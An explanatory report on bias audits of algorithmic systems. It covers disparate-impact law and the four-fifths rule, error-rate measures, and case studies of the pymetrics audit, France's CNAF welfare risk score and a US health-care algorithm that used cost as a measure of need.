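# Auditing AI systems for bias: what audits of code, data, explanations and altered inputs can and cannot detect

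## What a bias audit looks for

A bias audit is a systematic check of whether a system treats groups of people differently or produces unequal results for them. The practice is older than AI, and US employers have had to answer for the effects of their hiring tests since the early 1970s. Software now plays a part in many more decisions. It can affect which applicants a recruiter sees, which benefit claims an agency investigates for fraud, which patients a hospital enrols in extra care and which defendants a judge releases before trial. Hiring has the best-documented audits, partly because some places, including New York City, require employers to publish them. Burrows (2026) warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal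 Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

### Hand-written programs and trained models

That difficulty comes largely from how developers build these systems. In a conventional program, a person writes each rule. If a screening program rejects applicants without a driving licence, a programmer who finds the line of code responsible knows that the program will reject every applicant without one.

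A trained model is instead built from examples. The developer gathers, say, 20,000 old résumés and labels each with the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as whether the applicant got an interview. A training program then goes through the examples many times, comparing the model's predictions with the labels and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, to reduce the errors. A simple model may have a few dozen parameters, while a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has billions. Nobody writes down what the finished model should do with a foreign degree or two years out of work, and an auditor usually can't look that up in any single place in the model.

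Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the learning algorithm, the model's design and the settings the developer picks. Even the same training procedure can produce different models, for instance when the parameters start from different values. These models may differ in accuracy and in fairness. Researchers call this "model multiplicity" or "underspecification", and it limits what an auditor can conclude from code or data alone.

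Real products mix ordinary code with learned models. Cen and Alur describe a hiring pipeline that sorts each résumé into a job category, sends it to a suitable model, which returns a score between 0 and 1, and compares that score with a threshold to produce a recommendation. The threshold is ordinary code or a menu setting, and a badly chosen one can exclude people as effectively as anything the model has learned.

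### Who is involved, and what an auditor can see

The provider is the company that builds or sells the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it on people, such as an employer or a public agency. One provider may sell the same hiring tool to hundreds of employers, each of which decides which jobs to use it for and how high a score an applicant needs. The evidence tends to be split between them, with the provider holding the code and training data and the deployer knowing who applied and who got through.

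The auditor may be an employee of the audited organisation, an outsider it hires, or a third party it does not pay, such as a regulator, journalist or university researcher. What any auditor can find out depends on their access to the system.

With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs, as anyone using a chatbot can. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model itself, including its learned parameters. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to crash-testing it and also examining every component. Levels of access between these two are often called grey-box. For example, a screening system might answer "reject" for two applicants when its internal probabilities put one just below the cutoff and the other far below it. An auditor who can see those probabilities can detect a disadvantage that the answers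 alone don't reveal.

Cen and Alur use "white-box" for access to the parameters, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the training data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) adopt a typology that classes documents such as design notes and internal test results separately, as "outside-the-box" access. To compare past decisions statistically, an auditor needs the deployer's records, together with the race, sex or age of the people in them. Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs, but Cen and Alur make a good case that black-box access is the minimum, because an auditor can learn how a particular system behaves only from the trained model itself.

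### Treatment, impact, proxies and labels

Bias audits take most of their vocabulary from discrimination law, which restricts unequal treatment based on protected attributes such as race, sex, age and disability.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. For example, a screener takes points off an applicant because she is a woman.

A rule has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but produces substantially worse results for a protected group. For example, a minimum height for warehouse staff excludes far more women than men. US hiring guidance calls this adverse impact.

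The leading US case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required applicants for certain jobs to have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black candidates, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers the consequences of a hiring practice as well as the motive.

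*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps that a disparate-impact claim now goes through at trial. First, the complainant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would do less harm. A bias audit mostly supplies evidence for the first step. It can find that a screening tool passes fewer women and still leave open whether the tool measures something the job requires.

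A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute. A postcode, for example, can be a proxy for ethnicity in a city where ethnic groups live in different districts. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of weightlifting ability, which correlates strongly with sex. Because of proxies, deleting the protected attribute from the data often fails to remove the bias. A model trained without a field marked "sex" can still use the sports, first names and women's colleges on a résumé as proxies for it.

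Label bias occurs when the outcome a model learns to predict contains an error that disadvantages one group. For example, a model that learns to predict crime from arrest records overstates crime in the districts that police patrol most heavily. The model may reproduce its labels almost perfectly and still be biased, because the error is in the labels.

Unequal results are not always unlawful, or even unfair. Ferrer and colleagues imagine a hiring algorithm that favours young applicants. They argue that it discriminates only if the context does not justify hiring more young people than old, so the ratio of young to old hires cannot by itself show whether it discriminates.

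### Measuring a difference

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the system recommends or passes. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screener passes 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, and the women's impact ratio is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70.

Some tools score candidates and leave the choice to a recruiter, so there are no passes or fails to count. For these tools, New York City's audit law bases the ratio on a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits*.

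An impact ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule, the US rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the gap is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not if the numbers are small and the gap could be due to chance.

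Both exceptions matter in practice. If a screener passed men and women at the same rate, a gap as large as 60 to 42 among 100 applicants of each sex would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. With ten of each, 6 men and 4 women passing gives a lower ratio (0.67 rather than 0.70), but a gap that size could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 of each and pass rates of 60% for men and 54% for women, 600 fewer women than men pass. The ratio is 0.90, which is above the threshold, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

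The legal test is the three-step one, not the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC has described as "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted by Gerchick and colleagues). The guidelines also leave out age and disability, which other statutes cover. Under the guidelines, if the whole hiring process for a job shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine its separate parts, so a biased screener can go unexamined if later interviews even out the numbers. The rule has no official standing outside the US, and Ferrer and colleagues found that the European Union had set no strict threshold of its own.

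The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, which pressures employers to take race into account. The office would presume that a hiring requirement is job-related unless it is irrational or arbitrary, a standard much easier for employers to meet than the one in the guidelines. National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. Title VII remains in force, and employers still face private lawsuits and state laws based on disparate impact, so they have reason to keep calculating impact ratios.

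Error rates, unlike selection rates, take account of who deserved to pass. A résumé screener produces a false negative when it rejects an applicant who could do the job, and its false negative rate is the share of all such applicants that it rejects. It produces a false positive when it passes an applicant who could not do the job, and its false positive rate is the share of all such applicants that it passes. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women in the example could do the job.

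| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Capable applicants who pass | 45 | 35 |
| Other applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Other applicants who pass | 15 | 7 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 42% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 14% |

A capable woman is three times as likely as a capable man to be rejected, and an incapable man is about twice as likely as an incapable woman to be accepted. Which error causes harm depends on how the system is used. In criminal justice, a "positive" usually means a prediction that someone will reoffend, so a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. Journalists at ProPublica compared such error rates for COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, and Zaccour and colleagues credit that comparison with first revealing the score's racial disparities.

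A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score turn out to do equally well, on average, whichever group they belong to. If 60% of the men who score 70 turn out to do the job well, compared with 75% of the women who score 70, the score understates how well the women will do, and a single pass mark holds them to a higher standard.

These measures can pull against each other. Write *p* for the share of a group that is capable, FNR and FPR for its false negative and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of those passed who are capable. Counting the people in each cell of the table gives

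FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose 50% of applicants in one group and 30% in another are capable, and a screener has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in both. The formula gives a false positive rate of 20% for the first group and just under 9% for the second. Unless prediction is perfect, a screener with equal PPV and equal FNR across these groups cannot also have equal false positive rates. An auditor therefore has to say which measure matters for the decision, and a provider who is free to choose can often find one that makes its screener look good.

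Measuring error rates and calibration also requires a trustworthy record of who could do the job, which employers seldom have. They never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and their record for the people they hired is often a manager's opinion.

### A screener with five faults

Bias can enter a single product in very different ways. Suppose a provider sells a résumé screener that scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and a large employer uses it for all its vacancies. The screener has five faults.

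1. A hand-written rule rejects applicants from certain postcodes before the model sees them. A programmer added it on the theory that people with long commutes soon quit. Most residents of those postcodes belong to one ethnic minority.
2. The model has learned to penalise career gaps. No one told it to. A man with a two-year gap loses as many points as a woman with one, but women have such gaps more often.
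3. The provider trained the model to predict the ratings that past managers gave their staff, and those managers undervalued Black employees. The model now undervalues Black applicants in the same way.
4. Few of the training résumés came from people over 55, and the model ranks older applicants less accurately. Some strong ones land near the bottom and some weak ones near the top, so their selection rate may look normal while their error rates are high.
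5. The employer accepts a score of 60 for most jobs but set its own cut-off of 85 for one, night-shift supervisor, and hardly any Hispanic applicants reach it. For other jobs the same model, with the same scores, causes no such gap.

Ferrer and colleagues sort the causes of bias into modelling, training and use, and the screener has some of each. The postcode rule is a modelling decision. The gap penalty, the managers' ratings and the shortage of data on older people come from training. The cut-off comes from use and would exist even if the provider had made no mistakes. The faults can also mask one another. If the postcode rule happens to reject more men than women, it will raise the women's impact ratio and hide part of the gap penalty's effect on them.

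Auditors can look for faults like these in five ways:

- A source-code audit reviews the program that trains or runs the system, including its hand-written rules and settings.
- A training-data audit reviews the examples and labels from which the model learned.
- A decision-record audit compares, between groups, the decisions that the system has made about real people.
- An explanation audit uses evidence about which inputs, or which features inside the model, drive its outputs.
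- A perturbation test compares the system's outputs for two inputs that differ in one chosen detail, such as the applicant's name.

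## Audits of source code

Christian Sandvig and three co-authors proposed the source-code audit, which they called a "code audit", in 2014 as one of five designs for auditing algorithms. In other designs, which Kun (2025) summarises in *Can AI be Accountable?*, researchers record how a system behaves when real or simulated users interact with it. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that Sandvig and colleagues assumed the code would be public, so the company would not need to know about the audit. Providers of hiring software rarely publish all their code, so an auditor usually needs the provider's consent or a legal right to see it.

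### What the auditor reads

In a product like the résumé screener with five faults, the code first cleans the data. It may discard incomplete records or fill the blanks with typical values, and either choice can hurt a group whose records have more blanks. The code then lists the features, which are the inputs that the model may use. An auditor checks this list for race, sex or age, and for likely proxies such as postcodes. The training code specifies the outcome to predict and the type of model to fit. An auditor who read it would learn that the screener predicts managers' ratings, but not that the managers undervalued Black staff.

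The model is used alongside hand-written rules and thresholds. The screener's postcode rule may be a single line of code. Thresholds are often stored in a settings file that each employer controls, so an auditor who receives only the provider's program may never see them. Some products also include a fairness check that calculates impact ratios before a model goes into use. The auditor needs to know which groups the check compares, at which cut-off, and whether an employee can release a model without running the check. If a checklist or approval procedure is meant to prevent that, the auditor has to look beyond the program.

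Reading source code can settle some questions that no number of test runs could. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) explain in *Accountable Algorithms* that computer scientists look for invariants, which are facts about a program that hold for every input. If a résumé-screening program never loads the field that records sex, no entry in that field can change a score. Testers who submitted thousands of résumés could say only that they had not seen the field affect a score. An auditor can also compare the software with its documentation, for instance to see whether a provider that promises to test every model has written code that does so.

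Even experts miss errors when they read code. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a serious internet security flaw that was caused by a common programming error and went unnoticed for two years, although anyone could read the code. Programs also depend on other software, and the same line of code can behave differently when the version of that software changes. A reader also can't tell from a file whether the company uses it. It often helps to run the program as well as read its code. If the code shows that the program treats a whole class of inputs alike, one test can stand for the class.

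### The pymetrics audit

Researchers from Northeastern University did both in summer 2020, when they audited pymetrics, a start-up that sold candidate screening to employers. They thought this might be the first publicly documented fairness audit by outside investigators with a private company's cooperation. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues reported the results to the company in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, and published a paper with pymetrics staff in 2021.

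Applicants played twelve online games based on psychological studies, and pymetrics turned their play into numerical features, 64 of them in the code that the auditors examined. For each job it built a separate model, using three sets of players:

- The "in group" consisted of the client's own high performers in that job, typically 50 to 100 people.
- The "out group" was a sample of past players, chosen to resemble the likely applicants.
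- The "bias group" typically held more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their sex and race.

The software used the first two sets to train a support vector machine, a type of model that finds the boundary best separating two groups of examples. The further an applicant's play fell on the high performers' side, the higher the score. The software searched through combinations of features for a model that predicted well with little bias, which it measured on the bias group. Two cut-offs, usually at the 50th and 70th percentiles, sorted applicants into "not recommended", "recommended" and "highly recommended". The company promised to deploy only models with an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at both percentiles.

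The auditors asked five questions about that promise:

1. Does the code calculate impact ratios correctly, for the two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups that the EEOC defines?
2. Do the models take race or sex as an input?
3. Can faulty or deliberately biased training data get past the fairness check?
4. Do safeguards exist against staff who make mistakes or cheat?
5. Do assumptions made in preparing the data distort the check?

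The auditors of pymetrics agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule, the choice of groups or the practice of testing models only after training. They also did not examine combined groups such as Black women, the checks that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants after deployment, or whether the games predict job performance. None of the seven groups in the audit was defined by age or disability.

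pymetrics supplied internal manuals and eight notebooks, files that combine code with its results. One was the blank template from which its data scientists started each project. Six came from recent client projects. pymetrics had picked five of those at random, and the sixth was for a client that wanted extensive changes to the fairness test. The eighth notebook, from another completed project, came with its training and test data and got most of the auditors' attention. They worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up, and at the end they watched an employee train, test and deploy a model.

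Reading the code was enough to answer the first two questions. The code calculated impact ratios correctly. The inputs included neither race nor sex, nor any obvious proxy such as a postcode, and pymetrics used demographic data only to evaluate features and models. Finding less obvious proxies required data. Depending on the statistical test, between 19 and 30 of the 64 features differed significantly between men and women, so the way people played carried some information about their sex, though with thousands of players even a small difference can be significant.

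For the third question, the auditors ran the software on doctored training data. They had in mind a client that supplied a demographically uniform set of employees, or one that had a single employee play the games 50 times and passed the results off as 50 people's. Some of the invented data over-represented White men. Every path through the notebook led to the check, and the software either found a model that passed or stopped without finding one.

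A data scientist could still train a model, skip the check and upload the result, because the software did not prevent this and the production system did not repeat the test. Instead, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which the data scientist had to fill in and a second data scientist had to review before release. The auditors considered this reasonable protection, since two employees would have to collude to release a biased model on purpose. An audit of the code alone would have found the gap but missed this procedure.

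On data preparation, the auditors concentrated on missing values, which pymetrics replaced with the median for all players. Black players tended to have more missing values, so more of their data was replaced. The auditors deleted known values from complete records and tried seven ways of restoring them, of which the median was the least accurate. They then recalculated the impact ratios of one client's model, using each of the other methods to fill in missing values. The model still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

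The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but they stated limits to that finding. They had assumed that the company gave them its real code and data, although the live demonstration gave some support for this assumption. Their result covered only the standard product in summer 2020, not versions customised for clients. They could not check directly whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a given job. The group contained only past players who had answered an optional survey. According to pymetrics, more than 75% of players answered it. The auditors took "some reassurance" from a pymetrics study of applicant data from four clients, which found no sign that willingness to answer varied between groups.

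The design has two further weaknesses. First, pymetrics used the same bias group to search for a model and to test it, so a model that only just passed might fall short with new applicants. Second, the promise covered only the 50th and 70th percentiles, but clients could choose their own cut-offs, so an employer that interviewed only the top tenth of applicants would get no assurance from it.

pymetrics paid for the audit, through a research contract with Northeastern. Four of the eight authors of the published paper worked for the company. According to the paper, they contributed to its background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The Northeastern team alone wrote the earlier report, though at pymetrics' request it removed a section on model training from the public version. The auditors took several steps to protect their independence.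 They received all the money before they delivered their findings, and they did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned. They kept the right to publish unfavourable results, after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. The contract and budget are public, on a page called *Algorithm Audits* that Wilson maintains. These terms protected the answers better than the questions, because pymetrics had agreed the scope in advance.

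The audit is good evidence that pymetrics tested its standard models the way it said it did. Determining whether real applicants from different groups passed at similar rates requires records of real decisions, and a 2026 study of pymetrics examined that question.

### Why training code says little about a trained model

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues argue, against a common view among legal scholars, that publishing source code is never enough by itself to make automated decisions accountable, and is often unnecessary. They consider publication especially unsuited to machine learning, where "source code alone teaches a reviewer very little" because the code contains the learning method and the decision rule comes from the data.

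A very small model shows why. Suppose a provider's program fits a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of trained model, with a single input *g*, which is 1 if the applicant has a career gap and 0 if not. The model estimates the probability that a manager would rate the applicant highly as

P = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* + *bg*)).

The source code contains this formula and a procedure for finding the parameters *a* and *b*. It doesn't contain their values.

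Suppose two employers use the program, each with records on 100 past employees who had a career gap and 100 who had none. At the first employer, managers gave high ratings to 50 of those without a gap and 20 of those with one. Training on these records gives *a* = 0 and *b* = −1.39, so an applicant with a gap gets a probability of 20% instead of 50%. At the second employer, managers gave high ratings to 50 in each group, so training gives *b* = 0 and a gap does not change the probability. An auditor who compared the two employers' programs would find them identical, even though one model penalises career gaps and the other ignores them.

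The pymetrics auditors faced this problem on a larger scale. The company had more than 600 active client projects between January and October 2020, and the auditors examined seven completed notebooks, with the data for only one of them. Because the software put every model through the same check, they could draw some conclusions about the standard models they had not seen, but they could not have determined which style of play any of those models rewarded.

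Kroll and colleagues propose building systems that can produce proofs of certain facts about how they work, above all that every decision followed the same rule, fixed in advance. They call this procedural regularity. Such a proof would answer an applicant who suspects that someone made an exception in her case, and the operator could offer it without publishing the rule. They acknowledge that it would not make the rule a good one. Kim (2017) presses that point in a reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory results. Kim is surely right about hiring, where a system can provably apply the same rule to everyone even if it learned that rule from unfair ratings.

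### When the code contains the decision rule

An auditor learns far more from a program that includes its parameters, if there are few enough to read. A good example comes from the French family-benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF). Since 2010 it has given households that receive benefits a risk score, which helps decide whom its staff investigate. The newspaper Le Monde used freedom-of-information law to obtain the code for three versions of the scoring program, one of them partly blacked out, and analysed it with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The newsroom's *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes the analysis.

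The version introduced in 2014 is also a logistic regression, with 33 variables. CNAF trained its models on households that it had investigated at random, and the program contains the resulting coefficients, which range from −0.81 to +0.89. It adds up the coefficients that apply to a household to get a raw score *r*, then converts *r* into a risk of 1/(1 + e^−*r*). A raw score of 0 gives a risk of 0.5, and adding a coefficient of 0.89 raises the risk to 0.71. Lighthouse Reports used a risk of 0.6 as the approximate threshold for investigation, because 89% of the households the model flagged had at least that risk.

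Anyone with the file can therefore see which circumstances count against a household. A low income raised the score, as did receiving the disabled adults' allowance while working. *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*, an analysis of the same code by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, found that receiving the allowance while working had one of the strongest effects. French law prohibits discrimination on grounds of disability and of economic vulnerability. In this case, reading the code was enough to show that the agency treated some disabled people as a higher risk because they received a disability benefit.

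The code also made a household's score depend on when it had last emailed the agency, a pattern few testers would have thought to look for. The score fell if the last email was sent within the past two months, rose if it was three to four months old, and fell again at five months. Lighthouse Reports calculated that the timing of this email alone could push a household with a score of 0.52 past the threshold.

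Both groups scored invented households to see how the variables worked together. Lighthouse Reports got an average of 0.33 for a family with a stable income and 0.66 for a person who worked and received disability benefits. La Quadrature du Net found that single parents scored higher than otherwise similar couples, although it found no variable for single parenthood in the code. One reason was a variable that counts the months worked in a year by all the adults in the household. The total can reach 24 for a couple but only 12 for a single parent.

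Such figures are rough, because real circumstances are correlated in ways that invented households may not reproduce. Lighthouse Reports notes that having a child aged 12 to 18 raises the score, but the parent of such a child is probably over 34, which lowers it. The journalists also lacked records of individual investigations, so they could not tell whether the model flagged women or ethnic minorities more often, or whether the groups it flagged had more errors in their claims.

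In January 2026 CNAF replaced the model and itself published the new code. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* says the model is meant to detect overpayments of at least €600 that have lasted six months or more. The agency excluded sex, address, nationality and records of how people contact it from the inputs. It kept some sensitive variables, such as the ages of children, where benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. No disability benefit remained among the final model's inputs.

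Outsiders can check such statements against the public code, which the agency's opponents soon examined. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing on behalf of 15 organisations, lists odds ratios from the code and the accompanying note. An odds ratio is the factor by which a circumstance multiplies the odds of an overpayment, other things being equal, and it equals e raised to the power of the coefficient. In the part of the model that covers the period before CNAF began to pre-fill income declarations, receiving more than €250 a month of an in-work benefit has an odds ratio of 2.7, and an income of twice the minimum wage has one of 0.5. The filing also notes a small discrepancy of the kind code audits are meant to find. According to the explanatory note, having a child in education raises the score, but the code also requires the child to be over 16.

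The code could not show who received the highest scores. According to the filing, CNAF's statisticians had compared recipients in the top 5% of scores with all recipients and found that single parents, particularly single mothers, and households with a foreign member were over-represented. The model uses neither sex nor nationality, so other variables evidently act as proxies for them. The claimants call this indirect discrimination. They say CNAF disputes the study's reliability and argues that it needs the model's criteria to calculate benefits anyway. The code cannot settle that dispute, because it does not show whether the higher scores reflect a real difference in overpayments, or whether such a difference would justify more investigations. By January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), 25 organisations were asking the Conseil d'État,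 France's highest administrative court, to ban the scoring.

### Which of the five faults the code reveals

A code audit of the résumé screener reliably finds the postcode rule if the auditor gets the whole program, not just the part that trains the model. The rule lists the postcodes, but the auditor still needs census figures or applicant records to learn that the rule mostly excludes one ethnic minority.

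An auditor reading the source code will find the night-shift cut-off only if the audit also covers the employer's settings. The provider's code lets employers choose their own cut-offs, and this employer's cut-off of 85 is stored in its account. The auditor can see from the settings that the threshold is strict, but needs the records to find out that hardly any Hispanic applicants reach it.

The career-gap penalty is in the model's parameters. If the screener were as simple as the French score, an auditor with the parameters could find the penalty as a negative coefficient. If it is a large neural network that takes the résumé's text as input, career gaps may not appear in the code.

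The code shows that the model predicts managers' ratings, which should prompt an auditor to ask how managers arrived at them, but it contains no evidence that managers undervalued Black employees. It also doesn't show the shortage of résumés from people over 55. An auditor might notice that the built-in fairness check leaves out age, or that the cleaning step discards long employment histories, but would have to open the training data to count the older applicants.

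## Audits of training data

The code of the résumé screener with five faults specifies the outcome that the model predicts, but the training examples are in a separate file. In a training-data audit, the auditor examines that file and asks where the records came from, how many there are for each group, who assigned the labels, whether the labels measure what matters, which inputs predict a protected attribute, and what is missing.

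Few outsiders get to audit training data. Ferrer and colleagues note that it usually contains personal information, so organisations keep it closed. Rotterdam agreed to show journalists the outline of its welfare-fraud algorithm, but it handed over the training data only by accident, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023).

### Who is in the data

How records got into the training data affects what a model can learn from them. The French benefits agency CNAF trained its risk score on households it had investigated at random, so they resembled benefit recipients in general. Amsterdam trained a welfare model on past investigations, most of which presumably began with a caseworker's suspicion. More than half of the people in its data were labelled "investigation worthy", according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, whereas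 caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all recipients. A model trained on such data has few ordinary cases to learn from and may flag far too many people.

The auditor then counts the examples from each group. Suppose that 600 of the screener's 20,000 training résumés, or 3%, came from people over 55, and that some pattern in the résumés correctly predicts ratings for 80% of younger people but only 50% of older ones. A model that relies on this pattern is right 79.1% of the time overall. Learning a separate pattern that is right for 80% of older people would raise that figure by less than one percentage point, so training for overall accuracy only weakly favors learning it.

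An audit is more useful if it counts labels as well as people. If managers gave high ratings to only 60 of the 600 older employees, the model has 60 examples of a successful older employee. The right comparison for the training data is with the people who will apply for the job, not with the general population, because a model can fail on people unlike those in its training data.

### Who assigned the labels

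For the screener, the auditor would ask what instructions managers received and whether managers who rated the same person agreed. Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

A gap in average ratings between Black and White employees is a warning, but it does not prove that the ratings are biased. A second measure of performance, such as the number of customer complaints each person resolved, would provide stronger evidence, though many employers don't have one. If Black employees who resolved as many complaints as their White colleagues still got lower ratings, the auditor would have good reason to suspect label bias.

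Even accurate labels can measure the wrong thing, as researchers discovered in US health care.

### The algorithm that used cost to measure need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

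The model used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted the cost of the patient's care in the current year, and hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of need. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the extra care, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

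The researchers obtained scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They linked the scores to insurance claims, which showed each patient's costs, and to health records, which contained diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure. They could check whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same costs, and whether they were equally ill.

Black and White patients with the same score had almost the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 a year, respectively, at the median score), so the model was well calibrated as a predictor of cost. But the Black patients were much sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

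The reason is that hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, about $1,800 less a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and bias among doctors. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of cost understated how much care Black patients needed.

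To estimate how many places in the programme this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted increase is for a hypothetical model with no racial gap in health at a given score, not the effect of any particular repair.

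To test possible repairs, the team trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method but different labels, and examined the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label the model predicts | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
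| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to health nearly doubled the Black share, although all three models predicted each outcome reasonably well. The manufacturer had no contact with the researchers until they had finished. It then repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

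An auditor with only the training data could have seen that the label was cost, and a sceptical one would have asked whether cost reflects need equally well for everyone. To answer that question, the researchers needed the model's scores and the patients' health records in addition to the training data. They also needed the hospital's records of race, which the model did not use.

### Which inputs predict a protected attribute

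Leaving race out of a model's inputs gives little protection if proxies for it remain, so the auditor has to look for them.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single inputs linked to a protected attribute, from complex proxies, which are sets of inputs that are linked to it when taken together. An auditor can find simple proxies by comparing each input with the attribute, but this misses complex ones. For example, an applicant's hobby, degree subject and first employer may together predict their sex well even if each is a poor predictor alone.

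To find complex proxies, the auditor trains a second model on the same inputs to predict the protected attribute, such as sex, instead of the job outcome. The auditor then tests this model on records held back from training. If it predicts sex much better than chance, the inputs together act as a proxy for sex.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) connected this test to the four-fifths rule in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They measured the guesses by the balanced error rate (BER), which is the average of the error rates for the two groups. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. If 90% of the people in a file are men, a model that always guesses "man" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything. Its error rate is 0% for men and 100% for women, so its BER is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

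The connection comes from treating a screener's decisions as guesses about sex. Suppose a screener passes a share *m* of men and a smaller share *w* of women. Guess "man" for everyone who passes and "woman" for everyone who fails. The guess is wrong for 1 − *m* of the men and *w* of the women, so

BER = (1 − *m* + *w*)/2 = 1/2 − (*m* − *w*)/2.

With pass rates of 60% and 42%, the BER is 41%. So if no model can guess sex from the inputs with a BER as low as 41%, no screener that uses only those inputs can produce a gap that wide.

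This assurance is much weaker when few applicants pass. A screener that passes 10% of men and 7% of women has the same impact ratio, 0.70, but gives a BER of 48.5%, which is hard to tell from chance. The result also depends on the auditor's skill, because a crude second model may miss patterns that the provider's model picks up.

If the second model predicts sex accurately, the auditor knows only that a disparate impact is possible, because the screener may give no weight to the inputs that reveal sex. At pymetrics, for example, many features differed between men and women, but the software found models that passed the four-fifths check. Deleting every proxy can also remove many inputs that are relevant to the decision. Feldman and colleagues propose altering the inputs so that no model can predict the protected attribute from them, and report that this preserves much of the useful information.

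### What is missing

An employer has performance ratings only for people it hired. If its recruiters used to reject most applicants with foreign degrees, the training data contains few such people, and those few may have been exceptional. Blank fields can be more common in one group, as they were among Black players in the pymetrics data. The data may also lack the context needed to interpret an input, such as whether an applicant spent a career gap caring for a child or looking for work.

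Training data often lacks protected attributes, and without them an auditor cannot count the groups or run the proxy test. Some auditors infer race from other details, but *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that this can hide real disparities or create false ones.

### What a data audit cannot settle

Even a thorough data audit cannot establish how a particular model behaves, because one dataset can produce many different models. Suppose the people with career gaps in the screener's file also tend to have less experience. A model could fit the managers' ratings about equally well by taking off points for the gap or for the shorter experience. Which it does may depend on a setting the developer chose. An experienced applicant who took two years out would lose points only if the model penalizes gaps.

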